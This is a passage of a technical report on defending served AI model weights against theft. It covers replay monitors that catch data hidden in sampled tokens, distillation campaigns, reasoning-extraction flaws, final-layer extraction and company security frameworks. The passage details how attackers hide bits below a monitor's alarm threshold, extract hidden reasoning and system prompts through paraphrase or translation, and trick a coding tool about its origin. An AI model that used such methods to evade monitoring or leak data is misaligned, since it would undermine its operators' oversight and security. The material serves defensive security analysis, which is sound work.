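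The alarm goes off when the average of the seven stakes reaches 200. By Ville's inequality, a gambler who can't expect to profit has at most a 0.5 percent chance of ever multiplying the stake by 200, however long the game lasts. Another 0.5 percent covers the chance that the researchers set one of the limits too low. The probability of any false alarm over the monitor's whole lifetime is therefore at most 1 percent.

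The team tested two kinds of attacker on four models, one with the seed and one without. Both attackers are inside the server, whereas in the exfiltration game the accomplice was the one who might lack the seed. An attacker without the seed sees the model's scores and hides data by choosing among the few highest-scoring tokens. The random numbers can put one of those tokens far ahead of the others, so some of the attacker's choices are far behind the correct token. An attacker with the seed can compute all the totals and changes a token only when the top two are nearly tied, sending the first for a 0 and the second for a 1.

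| Model | Honest tokens that mismatch | Without the seed: median answers until alarm | With the seed, medium rate: bits per token and share caught | With the seed, highest rate: bits per token and share caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.40% | 6 | 0.018, 46% | 0.036, 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.55% | 9 | 0.026, 100% | 0.047, 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1.75% | 10 | 0.024, 0% | 0.046, 1.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.65% | 14 | 0.017, 0% | 0.030, 0% |

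The shares caught are for sequences of 250 answers. The monitor caught every attacker without the seed, usually within 6 to 14 answers, and never raised a false alarm on honest answers. On the last two models, which are both mixture-of-experts, it did much worse against attackers with the seed. These models had three to four times as many benign mismatches as the other two, so a thief's changes stood out less. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, an attacker could send 0.03 bits per token for 250 answers without ever setting off the alarm.

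The team also tested the three-class rule from Rinberg and colleagues, with an alarm at the first dangerous token. It raised false alarms in 98 to 100 percent of honest sequences and missed every attacker who lacked the seed. Those attackers always chose tokens near the top of the model's ranking, which the rule classified as suspicious at worst, never dangerous. The false alarms occurred because the random numbers occasionally select a low-ranked token in honest traffic, and a mismatch there can fail both tests. The comparison is a little unfair, since Rinberg and colleagues never proposed such an alarm and left operators to decide how to combine tokens. But it shows that operators can't use the classes as an alarm until they have made that decision.

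The results may not carry over to a busy service. The inference server handled one request at a time, so it lacked the noise that comes from changing batch sizes. The 1,000 test sequences for each setting were also reshuffled versions of the same 250 answers. On the other hand, the team set the limits using only 125 honest answers per model. With so few, the monitor has to allow for an event in 5.6 percent of answers even if it never happened in those 125. A company with millions of logged answers could set much tighter limits and might catch some of the attackers this monitor missed.

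The false-alarm guarantee also requires the prompts, model and serving software to stay the same as when the operator set the limits. A new software version or a change in what customers ask can invalidate it. The operator also has to set the limits while the server is known to be clean. If a thief is already hiding data at that point, the operator will count the resulting mismatches as normal.

### What 0.03 bits per token adds up to

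One terabyte is 8 × 10¹² bits. At 0.03 bits per token, stealing that much takes

$$\frac{8 \times 10^{12}}{0.03} \approx 2.7 \times 10^{14} \text{ tokens}$$

or 267 trillion tokens. The example service that sends out 300 gigabytes of text a day produces 75 billion tokens daily, so the theft would take almost ten years even if the thief altered every answer. A service with Neon's estimated 625 billion output tokens a day would need 14 months.

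Compressing the weights helps the thief here too. Sending the 259-gigabyte compressed copy of the example model requires 69 trillion tokens, which would take the smaller service two and a half years but the larger one only 110 days. These times assume that an accomplice receives all of the company's answers. One who receives 1 percent of them would need 100 times as long. Whether an operator can accept such a slow leak is a separate decision.

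Replay can't be the main protection for encryption keys, because they are small enough to leak undetected. The 250 test answers from Qwen3-30B-A3B contained about 70,000 tokens, enough to carry some 2,100 bits without setting off the alarm. A strong encryption key has 256 bits, so the attacker could have sent eight of them. Rinberg and colleagues point out that a thief who has already copied an encrypted backup of the weights needs only the key. The operator should therefore keep the keys to backups off the inference servers.

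Judging by the table, keeping the seed from the attacker would help a lot, but an inference server normally needs the random numbers to pick tokens. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues mention an isolated sampler, which would take the scores from the inference server and choose the token. The attackers in their tests also needed the service to return the model's probabilities with its answers so that an accomplice could decode the message. Withholding the probabilities would defeat those codes, though a thief could design a slower one that needs only the text.

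### The cost of checking

Catching a crude thief takes few replays. If 1 percent of answers contain stolen data, a random sample of 460 has a 99 percent chance of including at least one of them, according to Rinberg and colleagues. A sample of 12,460 has the same chance of including at least 100. The example service sends about 150 million answers of 2,000 bytes each per day, so the larger sample is about one in 12,000 of a day's answers.

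Checking an altered answer only helps if the trusted server can recognise the alteration. If a thief sent raw weights in place of text, almost every token would fail the check, so one such answer would be enough. Detecting subtler attacks takes many answers from the same source, and the tests by Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues used sequences in which the thief had altered every answer. If the thief altered only one in 100, the unaltered answers would dilute the evidence. An operator may therefore want to track each server and account separately, and to check more answers from any that look slightly unusual.

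An operator could also check every answer. Because prefill is much faster than decoding, this would add very roughly a tenth to a third to the chip time spent writing answers, plus the time to read the prompts again. Most operators would probably find that too expensive a precaution against a theft that may never happen.

Replay also finds ordinary faults, which gives companies another reason to pay for it. Karvonen and colleagues cite a bug at Anthropic that stopped the model's most likely tokens from being sampled. The bug went unnoticed for weeks, and some answers to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters.

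### Speculative decoding

Many services use speculative decoding, which often makes generation 1.5 to 2.5 times as fast. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and the large model checks them all at once and keeps the ones it accepts. Neither Rinberg and colleagues nor Karvonen and colleagues tested speculative decoding.

The effect on replay depends on the acceptance rule. Some versions keep a proposed token only if the large model would have picked the same one, so the trusted server can check the answer as usual. Others also accept any token that the large model considers likely enough. This allows more tokens at each position, so a thief can hide more data. To narrow the choice again, the trusted server would have to replay the draft model too, and the log might need to record the draft model's proposals.

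In some versions of serving software, the sampler doesn't draw a random number when only one token is left to choose from. If the trusted server draws one anyway, its later random numbers won't match the original server's, and correctly sampled tokens after that point can look wrong.

### Customers' conversations in the log

The trusted server has to read customers' prompts and answers, so the company must keep a readable copy of conversations at least until it has checked them. That conflicts with promises to keep customers' data private. For example, Anthropic has described a design for confidential inference in which customers' data is decrypted only on machines with extra hardware protection. A company that made this promise would need the same protection for its trusted server.

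The operator can limit how much its staff see. The check runs automatically, so staff don't have to read the answers that pass. Rinberg and colleagues suggest counting each customer's suspicious tokens under a pseudonym that changes after a short period, and looking more closely only when a count gets too high. The operator could also delete the answers it didn't randomly select for checking, although investigators would have fewer answers to examine after an alarm.

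In principle, a server could use a cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof to show that it ran a calculation correctly without revealing the conversation to anyone. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* lists such proofs as one of three confidential ways to recompute answers. The other two put the recomputation inside an enclosure that one of the parties controls. For a model with 13 billion weights, one method that Karvonen and colleagues cite took more than 13 minutes to prove a single pass through the model. At that rate, proving a 2,000-token answer would take 18 days, which is too slow for a busy service.

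### A second place that holds the weights

The trusted server needs a complete copy of the weights, so it gives thieves another target. It is easier to defend than an inference server in one respect, because it doesn't need to send answers to anyone. If it reports a four-byte score for each of 12,460 answers a day, it sends out about 50 kilobytes a day. Sending out the 3.6-terabyte model at that rate would take nearly 200,000 years. The operator can enforce this low limit in hardware, or disconnect the server altogether and deliver the logs to it at set times. The server still needs guards and restrictions on staff access, like any other machine with the weights.

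Replaying the logs can also expose the trusted server to attack, because the logs contain the attacker's prompts. If a malicious prompt exploited a bug in the serving software, it could exploit the same bug on a trusted server running the same software, and the attacker could then make that server approve everything. The trusted server doesn't have to be fast, so the operator can avoid this by running different and much simpler software on it. Rinberg and colleagues also suggest using several trusted servers run by separate teams, or an older version of the code from before the attacker got in.

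But running different software on the trusted server causes more mismatches when nothing is wrong. When Karvonen and colleagues compared Hugging Face's software with vLLM on Qwen3-30B-A3B, the differences with no fault present were about as large as those caused by one of the faults they had introduced deliberately, and they left the Hugging Face results out of their main analysis for that model. A trusted server that closely resembles the inference server can detect smaller leaks but is more likely to share its bugs. An operator could use a closely matched server for most checks and an independent one to replay a smaller sample and confirm that the first can still be trusted.

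## What honest answers give away without any theft of weights

Replay can confirm that an answer came from the right model with the right seed, but it can't show what the customer will do with it. Some customers use the answers to train a competing model. Attackers can also take other valuable things from a serving cluster without copying the weights:

| Loss | What the attacker gets | Data needed | Main controls |
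|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | A separate model with some of the original's abilities | Millions of answers or more | Account checks, rate limits, withheld reasoning |
| Extraction through the API | The exact width of the model and one of its layers | Thousands of lists of token scores | Withheld or rounded probabilities |
| Theft of small secrets | A key, a password or a hidden prompt | Tens of bytes to a few kilobytes | Keeping secrets away from the model and its servers |
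| Unauthorised use | The model's work, done on the owner's chips | As little as one answer | Spending limits, billing checks, monitoring |

(The API, or application programming interface, is the connection through which customers' programs use the model.)

### Training a rival on the answers

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher. The student has its own weights and often a different architecture. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an industry brief from the Frontier Model Forum, describes distillation as a way to transfer capabilities "with minimal performance loss". Companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions, and the dispute is about outsiders distilling those models without permission.

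A distiller picks a skill, such as programming, sends the teacher many prompts that require it, and trains the student to predict the answers token by token. The teacher's intermediate reasoning is especially useful because it includes mistakes and corrections, so providers usually show customers only a summary. A distiller can also have the teacher grade answers. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek used Claude to supply scores for reinforcement learning.

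That post, from February, accused three Chinese companies of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million, Moonshot AI for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Anthropic's figures for the following months were much higher. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* reports that Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, peaking at nearly 3 million a day. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek*, reports a total of nearly 200 million exchanges in five campaigns. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI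 Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that seven companies were involved.

Even the largest of these campaigns would add little to egress traffic. At 500 tokens each, 151 million answers would come to about 300 gigabytes, which the example service sends out in one day. Alibaba would have received them over three months, so they would make up about 1% of the traffic in that period. Programming answers are often much longer, but even at ten times the length the share would be about a tenth.

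### The joint warning of September 2026

In a joint cybersecurity advisory that month, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made similar accusations against DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say these firms have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies consider distillation the core of the firms' development strategy.

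The firms allegedly got around regional bans through "transfer stations", grey-market services that forward requests and hide who sent them. They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers. If a provider blocked one route, their software automatically switched to another.

Some details in the advisory are inconsistent. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. Both came out after mid-2025, and the advisory itself dates R1 to early 2025. The list may cover later versions of DeepSeek's models, but it can't explain how good the first R1 was.

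The Chinese government rejected such charges in April, after a White House memo accused foreign entities, mostly in China, of industrial-scale distillation. The foreign ministry called the accusation "slander", according to *US accuses China of industrial-scale AI theft*, and the embassy called it baseless, according to *White House accuses China of industrial-scale distillation to copy US AI models*. Both replies predate the advisory and came from the government, not the six firms. DeepSeek's researchers had rebutted earlier allegations in 2025, according to *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026).

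Outsiders can't check most of the evidence. Anthropic says it relied on IP addresses, account metadata and reports from other companies. It would also benefit commercially from restrictions on these competitors. But the developers and the agencies describe much the same methods, and they seem unlikely to have invented campaigns of this size.

### How much capability gets across

One way to measure a student is by how much of the gap to the teacher it closes:

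$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{student after training} - \text{student before}}{\text{teacher} - \text{student before}}$$

*Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) measured how much of the gap between student and teacher models the students recovered. For example, a student that rises from 40 to 60 points when its teacher scores 80 has recovered half the gap. On summarising text, students with fewer than a billion weights recovered 92 percent of the gap in length but only 12 percent of the gap in faithfulness to the source.

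A single test score can overstate what a distiller has gained. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues that a student can match its teacher on the main test and still lack abilities that the test doesn't measure. In *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026), distillation even left some students worse at certain tasks than they were before the training.

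But a serious competitor would follow distillation with reinforcement learning. Javaheri and colleagues trained small models on mathematics and found that reinforcement learning usually worked better than distillation, and that using both, with distillation first, worked best. Distillation made the models more likely to solve a hard problem at least once in many attempts, and reinforcement learning could then make those successes more frequent.

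This order of training also weakened the common defence of hiding a model's full reasoning. After reinforcement learning, student models trained on reasoning reconstructed from summaries and final answers performed about as well as those trained on the full reasoning.

OpenAI got a different result. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests on programming and defensive security, students given the exact reasoning did better than those given summaries, even after some reinforcement learning. Both findings may be right, since OpenAI used only light reinforcement learning and different tasks, and its students apparently learned from the summaries themselves rather than from reasoning rebuilt from them. Javaheri and colleagues had the resources to run the full procedure only for students of up to 3 billion weights.

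None of these experiments approaches the scale of a campaign that uses 151 million exchanges to train a large model, so nobody outside the companies involved can say how much such a campaign transfers.

### Account checks, rate limits and altered answers

A single distillation prompt looks harmless, so the operator has to compare accounts to detect distillation. Anthropic's example is a request to act as an expert data analyst, which becomes suspicious only when variations arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Shared payment methods and synchronised traffic helped Anthropic connect the accounts it attributes to DeepSeek. The agencies also suggest looking for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and for subscriptions with far more traffic than one person could generate.

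Rate limits force a distiller to use more accounts. If each account could make only 100 requests a day, a campaign of 3 million exchanges a day would need 30,000 accounts. That costs more and leaves more traces, but it is still feasible. Anthropic found one proxy network that was running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixing distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

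Strict limits also hinder honest customers with heavy workloads. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) described this trade-off between preventing misuse and keeping access easy.

Some distillers have made their traffic even harder to recognise. According to ClawBeat, they fed conversations between their own models and real users to Claude, and silently rerouted customers' requests to it. These prompts look like ordinary traffic because real customers wrote them. Companies also bought transcripts of other people's conversations from resellers, which checks on the buyer's own account can't prevent. Built In's *America's Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now share information about distillation attempts. This should help against campaigns that spread their traffic over several providers.

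The agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers sent to suspected distillers so that they make worse training material. Javaheri and colleagues tested one such method on a student with half a billion weights. Alterations that cut the teacher's performance by 10 or 30 percent made the student worse at first, but reinforcement learning removed almost all of the difference. Only alterations that cut the teacher's performance by 86 percent did lasting damage, and they did so simply by making the teacher very bad.

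An operator could send such bad answers only to suspected distillers. But the agencies say distillers already test the quality of the answers they receive, so distillers would probably notice and switch accounts. A customer flagged by mistake would get worse answers without knowing why. The operator would also have to log each alteration, or replay would report it as tampering.

### Hidden reasoning and the compaction flaw

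Withholding the reasoning works only if customers can't extract it another way. On 30 September, OpenAI announced in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* that it had stopped an effort, dating back to early July, to extract protected reasoning from its models. The people behind it had manipulated the models into reproducing the reasoning, without breaking any encryption or entering a database.

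Xint, a company that uses AI to look for software flaws, published another route on 26 October. Conversations can grow too long for a model to read at once, so OpenAI offers compaction, in which a model condenses the conversation into an encrypted item that the customer can send back later but can't read. Mascellino (2026), in *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers*, reports that Xint could hide one model's reasoning in such an item and get a different model to reveal it.

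OpenAI had tightened its rules in August, after other researchers showed that a weaker model from the same company could read out a stronger model's encrypted reasoning. That attack also worked on Anthropic's and Google's models. The new rules stopped customers from passing reasoning directly to another model, but they didn't cover compaction. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 23 October and paid Xint $6,000. Xint argued that the flaw made large-scale distillation possible, though it didn't report training a model on what it extracted.

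The encryption held in both cases, but the service decrypted the reasoning for a model that would then repeat it to the customer. A provider can reduce this risk by tying each piece of reasoning to the conversation that produced it. According to O'Shei, OpenAI now drops the reasoning if a customer edits an earlier message, and checks for leaked reasoning in the requests its models make to outside tools. In an internal test, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0 percent of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 percent of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra.

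O'Shei objects to hiding the reasoning because customers pay for it and need it to notice when an AI agent is going wrong. Hiding it would be easier to justify if doing so reliably stopped distillers. Javaheri and colleagues found that, after further training, summaries and answers are nearly as useful to distillers as the full reasoning. If so, a provider would also have to withhold parts of the answers, such as steps in a proof that a mathematician had asked for.

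### Calculating a layer from the outputs

In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered the final layer of two OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for under 20 dollars in API fees. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* describes their method, which uses ordinary algebra and involves no training of a student model.

A model's last step multiplies a list of *d* internal numbers, *h*, by a matrix *W* that has one row for each token in the vocabulary:

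$$z = Wh$$

The result *z* contains a score for every token. There may be 100,000 scores, but they depend on only *d* numbers, where *d* is usually a few thousand. Someone who collects these lists of scores for many prompts will find that, after the first *d* lists, every further list is a combination of earlier ones. This reveals *d*, the model's width, which companies often keep secret.

The lists also reveal *W*, except for an unknown change of coordinates. For example, if the vocabulary has three tokens, the width is one and *W* is (2, 1, 0), then every list of scores is a multiple of *W*, such as (4, 2, 0) or (6, 3, 0). An observer learns the ratio 2 : 1 : 0 but can't tell whether *W* is (2, 1, 0) or (4, 2, 0).

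The team found widths of 1,024 for Ada and 2,048 for Babbage. They also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering its whole final layer would cost less than $2,000. No service returned complete lists of scores, but OpenAI's returned probabilities for the top few tokens and let customers raise the score of any token they chose, which together were enough to work out the remaining scores.

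OpenAI and Google changed their services in response. OpenAI's main change was to stop customers' adjustments from affecting the probabilities it returned, which blocked the cheapest version of the attack. A provider can go further by rounding the probabilities or not returning them, which also removes a place to hide stolen data.

The attack works only on a model's final layer. In a model with 1.8 trillion weights, a width of 16,000 and a vocabulary of 100,277 tokens, that layer would hold 1.6 billion weights, less than 0.1% of the total. The same algebra doesn't work on the earlier layers because there are non-linear steps between them.

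### Keys and hidden prompts

Limits on output volume give almost no protection to secrets that fit in a single answer. At 1.4 bits per token, a thief who controls an inference server could hide a 256-bit encryption key in 183 tokens of normal-looking text, and a slower leak could also escape detection by replay. The operator can keep such keys off the inference servers and replace them regularly, so that a stolen key soon stops working.

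An outsider can get a system prompt without breaking into anything. A system prompt is hidden instructions that a company places before the user's text, for example to make the model act as a bank's assistant. The model processes these instructions like any other text, so a user may be able to get it to repeat them. A 1,000-word prompt takes up only about 5 kilobytes, and every token of the answer that reveals it is genuine model output.

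The gateway can block answers that repeat long stretches of the system prompt, but a paraphrase or translation gets past this check. According to Сизов, one distiller used a similar trick to extract Claude's hidden reasoning, by presenting the request as a translation job. Companies should therefore assume that customers will eventually read their system prompts, and never put passwords in them.

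### Using the model in place

Some attackers only want to use the model. They may get access with a stolen key or credit card, or buy it through a reseller in a country where the provider doesn't offer its service. They don't need their own chips, and a single answer can be valuable if it helps them break into a bank. MiniMax allegedly did this as well as distillation. The agencies say MiniMax used Claude Code for its own software development and tried to trick the tool into believing it was a MiniMax product.

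Billing errors can also give away the model's work. *GhostCompact* (Becker, 2026) describes an accounting bug in OpenAI's API, again connected with compaction, that could have given customers nearly free use of its frontier models. An operator can look for such errors by comparing the tokens its chips process with the tokens it bills to customers. The same comparison might expose an intruder running private jobs on the inference servers, because those jobs would not appear on any customer's bill.

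Spending limits on each key reduce the damage if the key is stolen, and monitoring for misuse can catch dangerous requests no matter who pays for them. The owner can end unauthorised use by closing the account or replacing the key, although the attacker keeps any answers already received.

### Is weight security still worth the money?

Protecting the weights may look like a waste of money if competitors can train good models on answers they buy. Recent events partly support this view. Anthropic alone has reported about 200 million exchanges that it attributes to distillers, while no theft of weights had been confirmed and publicly documented as of December 2025.

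But a weight thief has the original model, with all its abilities, as soon as the copy is complete, while a distiller has only text and still needs a capable model to train and the chips to train it on. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from an American think tank, describes China's shortage of computing power as large and growing. That shortage gives Chinese firms a reason to distil, but it also limits how much they can do with the answers. A criminal group with no training cluster could do little with the answers, though it could run stolen weights on rented machines.

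Distillers also can't copy a model that they can't query, such as one that a developer keeps for internal use.

Distillation also takes time, during which the provider can close accounts, lower usage limits and withhold more of the reasoning. A distiller who wants the next model's abilities has to start collecting outputs again. None of these measures works against someone who has the weights. The thief can even use the stolen model as a teacher, with access to every output probability and all the hidden reasoning, and the provider can't monitor the queries.

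The argument is strongest for an older public model that several rivals have nearly matched. A stolen copy of that model isn't worth much to them, and its owner might reasonably spend any additional security money on account checks. For a company's best unreleased model, distillation is hardly a substitute for theft.

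## The exfiltration risk that operators accept

A company that serves a model can make weight theft slower and easier to detect, but it can't rule theft out. Residual risk is the risk that remains after all the defences are in place. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary rules for catastrophic risks, requires the company to estimate this "leftover risk" and explain whether the benefits of its models justify it. A company accepts the risk when it judges that the benefits justify it and keeps serving the model.

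### Accepted and overlooked risks

A company can only accept a risk it knows about. Suppose staff calculate that a thief would need three years to copy the weights under the egress limit, and management accepts that risk. If a forgotten backup cable bypasses the limit, the three-year estimate is wrong, and the company is also running a risk it never assessed.

Anthropic found a gap of this kind in a different safeguard. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons didn't run on traffic from outside contractors who gave feedback on the models. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, this affected about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have flagged, so the logs looked normal. Anthropic later reviewed stored conversations and found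 no evidence of concerning misuse, but it had to revise an earlier risk rating for the worse. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* treats this as the most serious disclosure in the report.

Weight security could fail the same way if one setting exempted a group of servers from both the egress limit and its logs. The logs would then show full compliance even if those servers exceeded the limit.

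### What an acceptance should specify

A statement that "the risk of theft is low" is nearly impossible to check. An outsider, or a new head of security, could check one that specified six things:

- The attacker. The same cluster can be safe from criminals and wide open to a state.
- The channel, such as answers, logs or a drive in somebody's pocket.
- The leak rate, in bytes per day, that the defences still allow.
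- The time to detection. This can be much longer than the time to respond. Contractors at outside companies obtained a key in April 2026 that gave them access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview model. Anthropic shut them out within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the model had been reachable for about two weeks.
- The value of the weights by the time the theft is complete, both to a competitor and to someone who wants to do harm.
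- The people who signed, and the date when their acceptance expires.

### Leaks that take hours, weeks or years

Rinberg and colleagues distinguish three kinds of leak by how much time the defender has.

A fast leak, such as the earlier example of 10,000 servers leaking at once, is over before anyone can respond to an alarm. An operator can accept this risk only if an automatic limit stops the transfer.

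An intermediate leak takes days or weeks, so staff can stop it if they notice it. Whether operators should accept the risk therefore depends mainly on how quickly they would detect a leak. Few can have measured this well, since they have presumably had few real thefts to learn from.

A slow leak takes months or years, and the stolen model may be outdated by then. Rinberg and colleagues designed their replay checks so that a thief who sends data any faster is likely to get caught. They suggest that extremely slow leaks may not matter economically to either the thief or the operator.

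This is probably right for a competitor, but weights can stay dangerous long after they stop being worth money. A model that can help an amateur produce a pathogen doesn't lose that ability when its owner releases a better one. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic says that some of its older, less capable models still require its stronger protections.

A better test is whether people can get the same abilities elsewhere. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) argues that higher security brings little benefit if other public models have similar capabilities and weaker protection. Under this test, a theft matters little once anyone can download an equivalent model. The commentary on Anthropic's August report argues that this has already happened to Mythos 5 because, in its author's opinion, the freely available GLM 5.3 is equally capable. But an operator that accepts a two-year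 leak today has to guess what will be freely available in two years.

The thief may not need a complete copy either. The compression experiments described earlier kept some information about every weight, so they are only indirect evidence about a copy with whole sections missing. Still, a thief with 90 percent of the weights and enough computing power might train replacements for the rest. A thief can also start with the most valuable part, such as a private adapter. An operator should therefore estimate how much a thief could take in a month as well as how long a full copy would take.

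The slow rate also applies only to the channel the operator measured. Rinberg and colleagues assume that nobody steals a drive or uploads the weights from a developer's laptop. They also exclude models that reveal their own weights as intended behaviour, because replay would confirm that the answer was genuine.

### Which attackers the companies leave out

Anthropic is the most explicit of the large developers. Its AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, covers its more capable models. Despite the similar name, it isn't RAND's SL3. Anthropic wants ASL-3 to stop most thieves without state backing, including criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. The February report puts these attackers "explicitly out of scope":

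- state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, for example with new methods of attack or by recruiting its staff
- about ten other groups with state-level resources or backing
- "sophisticated insiders", meaning staff who have lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access

An ordinary engineer with the right login counts as a sophisticated insider, because the definition depends on access rather than skill. RAND's SL3 covers insiders, so ASL-3 falls short of SL3 in protecting the weights from the people best placed to steal them.

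Anthropic has given two different reasons for leaving these insiders out. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, it widened an exclusion that had covered only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. It argued that the dangers in question didn't warrant the extra protection. In its biological weapons scenarios, large numbers of people used an unguarded model, and it thought a universal jailbreak (a way of getting past all the safeguards) was more likely to make this possible than theft. Few employees were in a position to steal the weights anyway. This argument doesn't account for the possibility that a single employee publishes the weights, which would give everyone an unguarded model.

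By February 2026, the stated reason was that stopping such people required "security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". This reason is more candid, and it means the company needs a plan and a budget for achieving that protection, rather than just an occasional check that the protection is still unnecessary.

States and sophisticated insiders were still out of scope in August. Anthropic said then that no frontier developer could stop them. It expected the problem to get worse because its models run at a growing number of sites with uneven security, AI is improving attackers' abilities faster than defences mature, and its own efforts to make distillation and anonymous use harder make stealing the weights comparatively more attractive.

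Google sets a model's security level by what the model can do. Models that could give serious help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or large-scale manipulation get its Security Level 2+, which is RAND's SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced groups without state backing. Google recommends SL3 for models that have substantially accelerated AI research and SL4 for models that could replace any of its own AI research teams, but stresses that the whole field must adopt SL4. These levels are minimums, and Google says its actual security is often higher.

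Google doesn't list the attackers it leaves out, but its reasons make the omission fairly clear. It admits that states might want a model that is good at cyberattacks, but expects automated defence to limit the damage. It therefore concludes that higher security "and the resulting costs to innovation" are "likely not warranted". It also argues that the groups who would gain most from using a model for biological and similar weapons are unlikely to be able to steal it. That assumes the thief and the eventual user are the same, but a more capable thief could sell the weights to such a group or put them online.

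Google also allows itself weaker security than it recommends if this matches what other developers apply to similar models. If every developer followed that rule, none would have to improve. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary that generally welcomes the new version, criticises the framework’s reliance on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

OpenAI says the least about attackers. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, it deploys a model with "High" capabilities only after it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks, and it requires safeguards during development too for "Critical" capabilities. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements, lists encryption, approval by several people, detailed logs and restricted egress for sandboxed models. It doesn't name any attacker that OpenAI doesn't expect to stop, or claim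 any RAND level. A critic had already asked for this information in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, with Anthropic's policy as the model. OpenAI had another chance to add it in August 2026, when it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework again, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

| Standard | Attackers it should stop | Attackers left out | Compared with RAND's levels |
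|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ASL-3 | Most groups without state backing, less sophisticated insiders | States that target the company, about ten comparable groups, sophisticated insiders | Near SL3 for outsiders, below it for insiders |
| Google, models with dangerous uses | Insiders, well-resourced groups without state backing | States, by implication | Between SL2 and SL3 |
| Google, models that speed up or automate AI research | Those covered by SL3 or SL4 | Top-priority state operations, by implication | SL3, or SL4 if the whole field adopts it |
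| OpenAI | Not specified | Not specified | No level given |

In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, counts twelve developers that have published such policies, including Meta, Naver and Cohere.

Anthropic thinks developers need roughly SL4, the first level meant to stop most state operations, for models that can automate AI research or replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological weapons. But it recommends this to the whole industry and says it can't commit to following it alone. None of the three companies publicly promises to stop a determined state from stealing the weights of a model it serves to the public today.

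### What the law requires

Governments have mostly turned the companies' own approach into law. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from GovAI, points out that company policies were a foundation for California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act.

SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they keep insiders and outsiders from altering or transferring their unreleased weights. "Unreleased" means not available for download, so the weights behind a public chatbot count. The law doesn't set a minimum level of security, and a company could comply by honestly describing modest defences. Developers must also report weight thefts that lead to death or injury, but that requirement doesn't cover a theft that has not yet hurt anyone, when a warning would be most useful.

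The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. It requires more than SB 53 on this point. A company that signs must state which attackers its security should stop and put suitable defences in place. Those attackers must include insiders, outsiders without state backing, and any others the company should expect given what its models can do. A standard that leaves out the company's best-placed insiders may not meet this requirement.

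The Code doesn't require a particular RAND level. METR's earlier template for company frameworks set a minimum of SL3, with higher levels for riskier models. METR's later *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) draws mainly on the Code.

OpenAI says it records why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might invalidate that reasoning. This is a good practice for weight theft in particular, because traffic and compression can change enough within months to alter whether the risk is acceptable.

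### A sample risk statement

A hypothetical company serves the 3.6-terabyte example model and sends out 300 gigabytes of answers a day. Separate devices limit outgoing data to 25 gigabytes an hour and 330 gigabytes a day. The company assumes a thief can compress the weights to 259 gigabytes.

In this example, a criminal group has taken over the inference servers but not the egress limits, the logs or the trusted server that replays answers. The group's customer accounts receive a tenth of all answers, and it can hide 0.03 bits per token despite replay, as in the tests described earlier. The detection figures are invented.

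| | Taking the whole connection | Using only spare capacity | Hiding data in answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak rate | 25 GB an hour | 30 GB a day | 28 MB a day |
| Time for a full copy | 10 hours | 8.6 days | 25 years |
| Detection | Within an hour, because customers lose service | 30 percent chance each day | None assumed |
| Value of the weights by then | Full | Full | Unknown |

The thief who takes the whole connection loses access after an hour, with about a tenth of the compressed copy. The one who uses spare capacity has to stay undetected for 8.6 days, and the chance of that is

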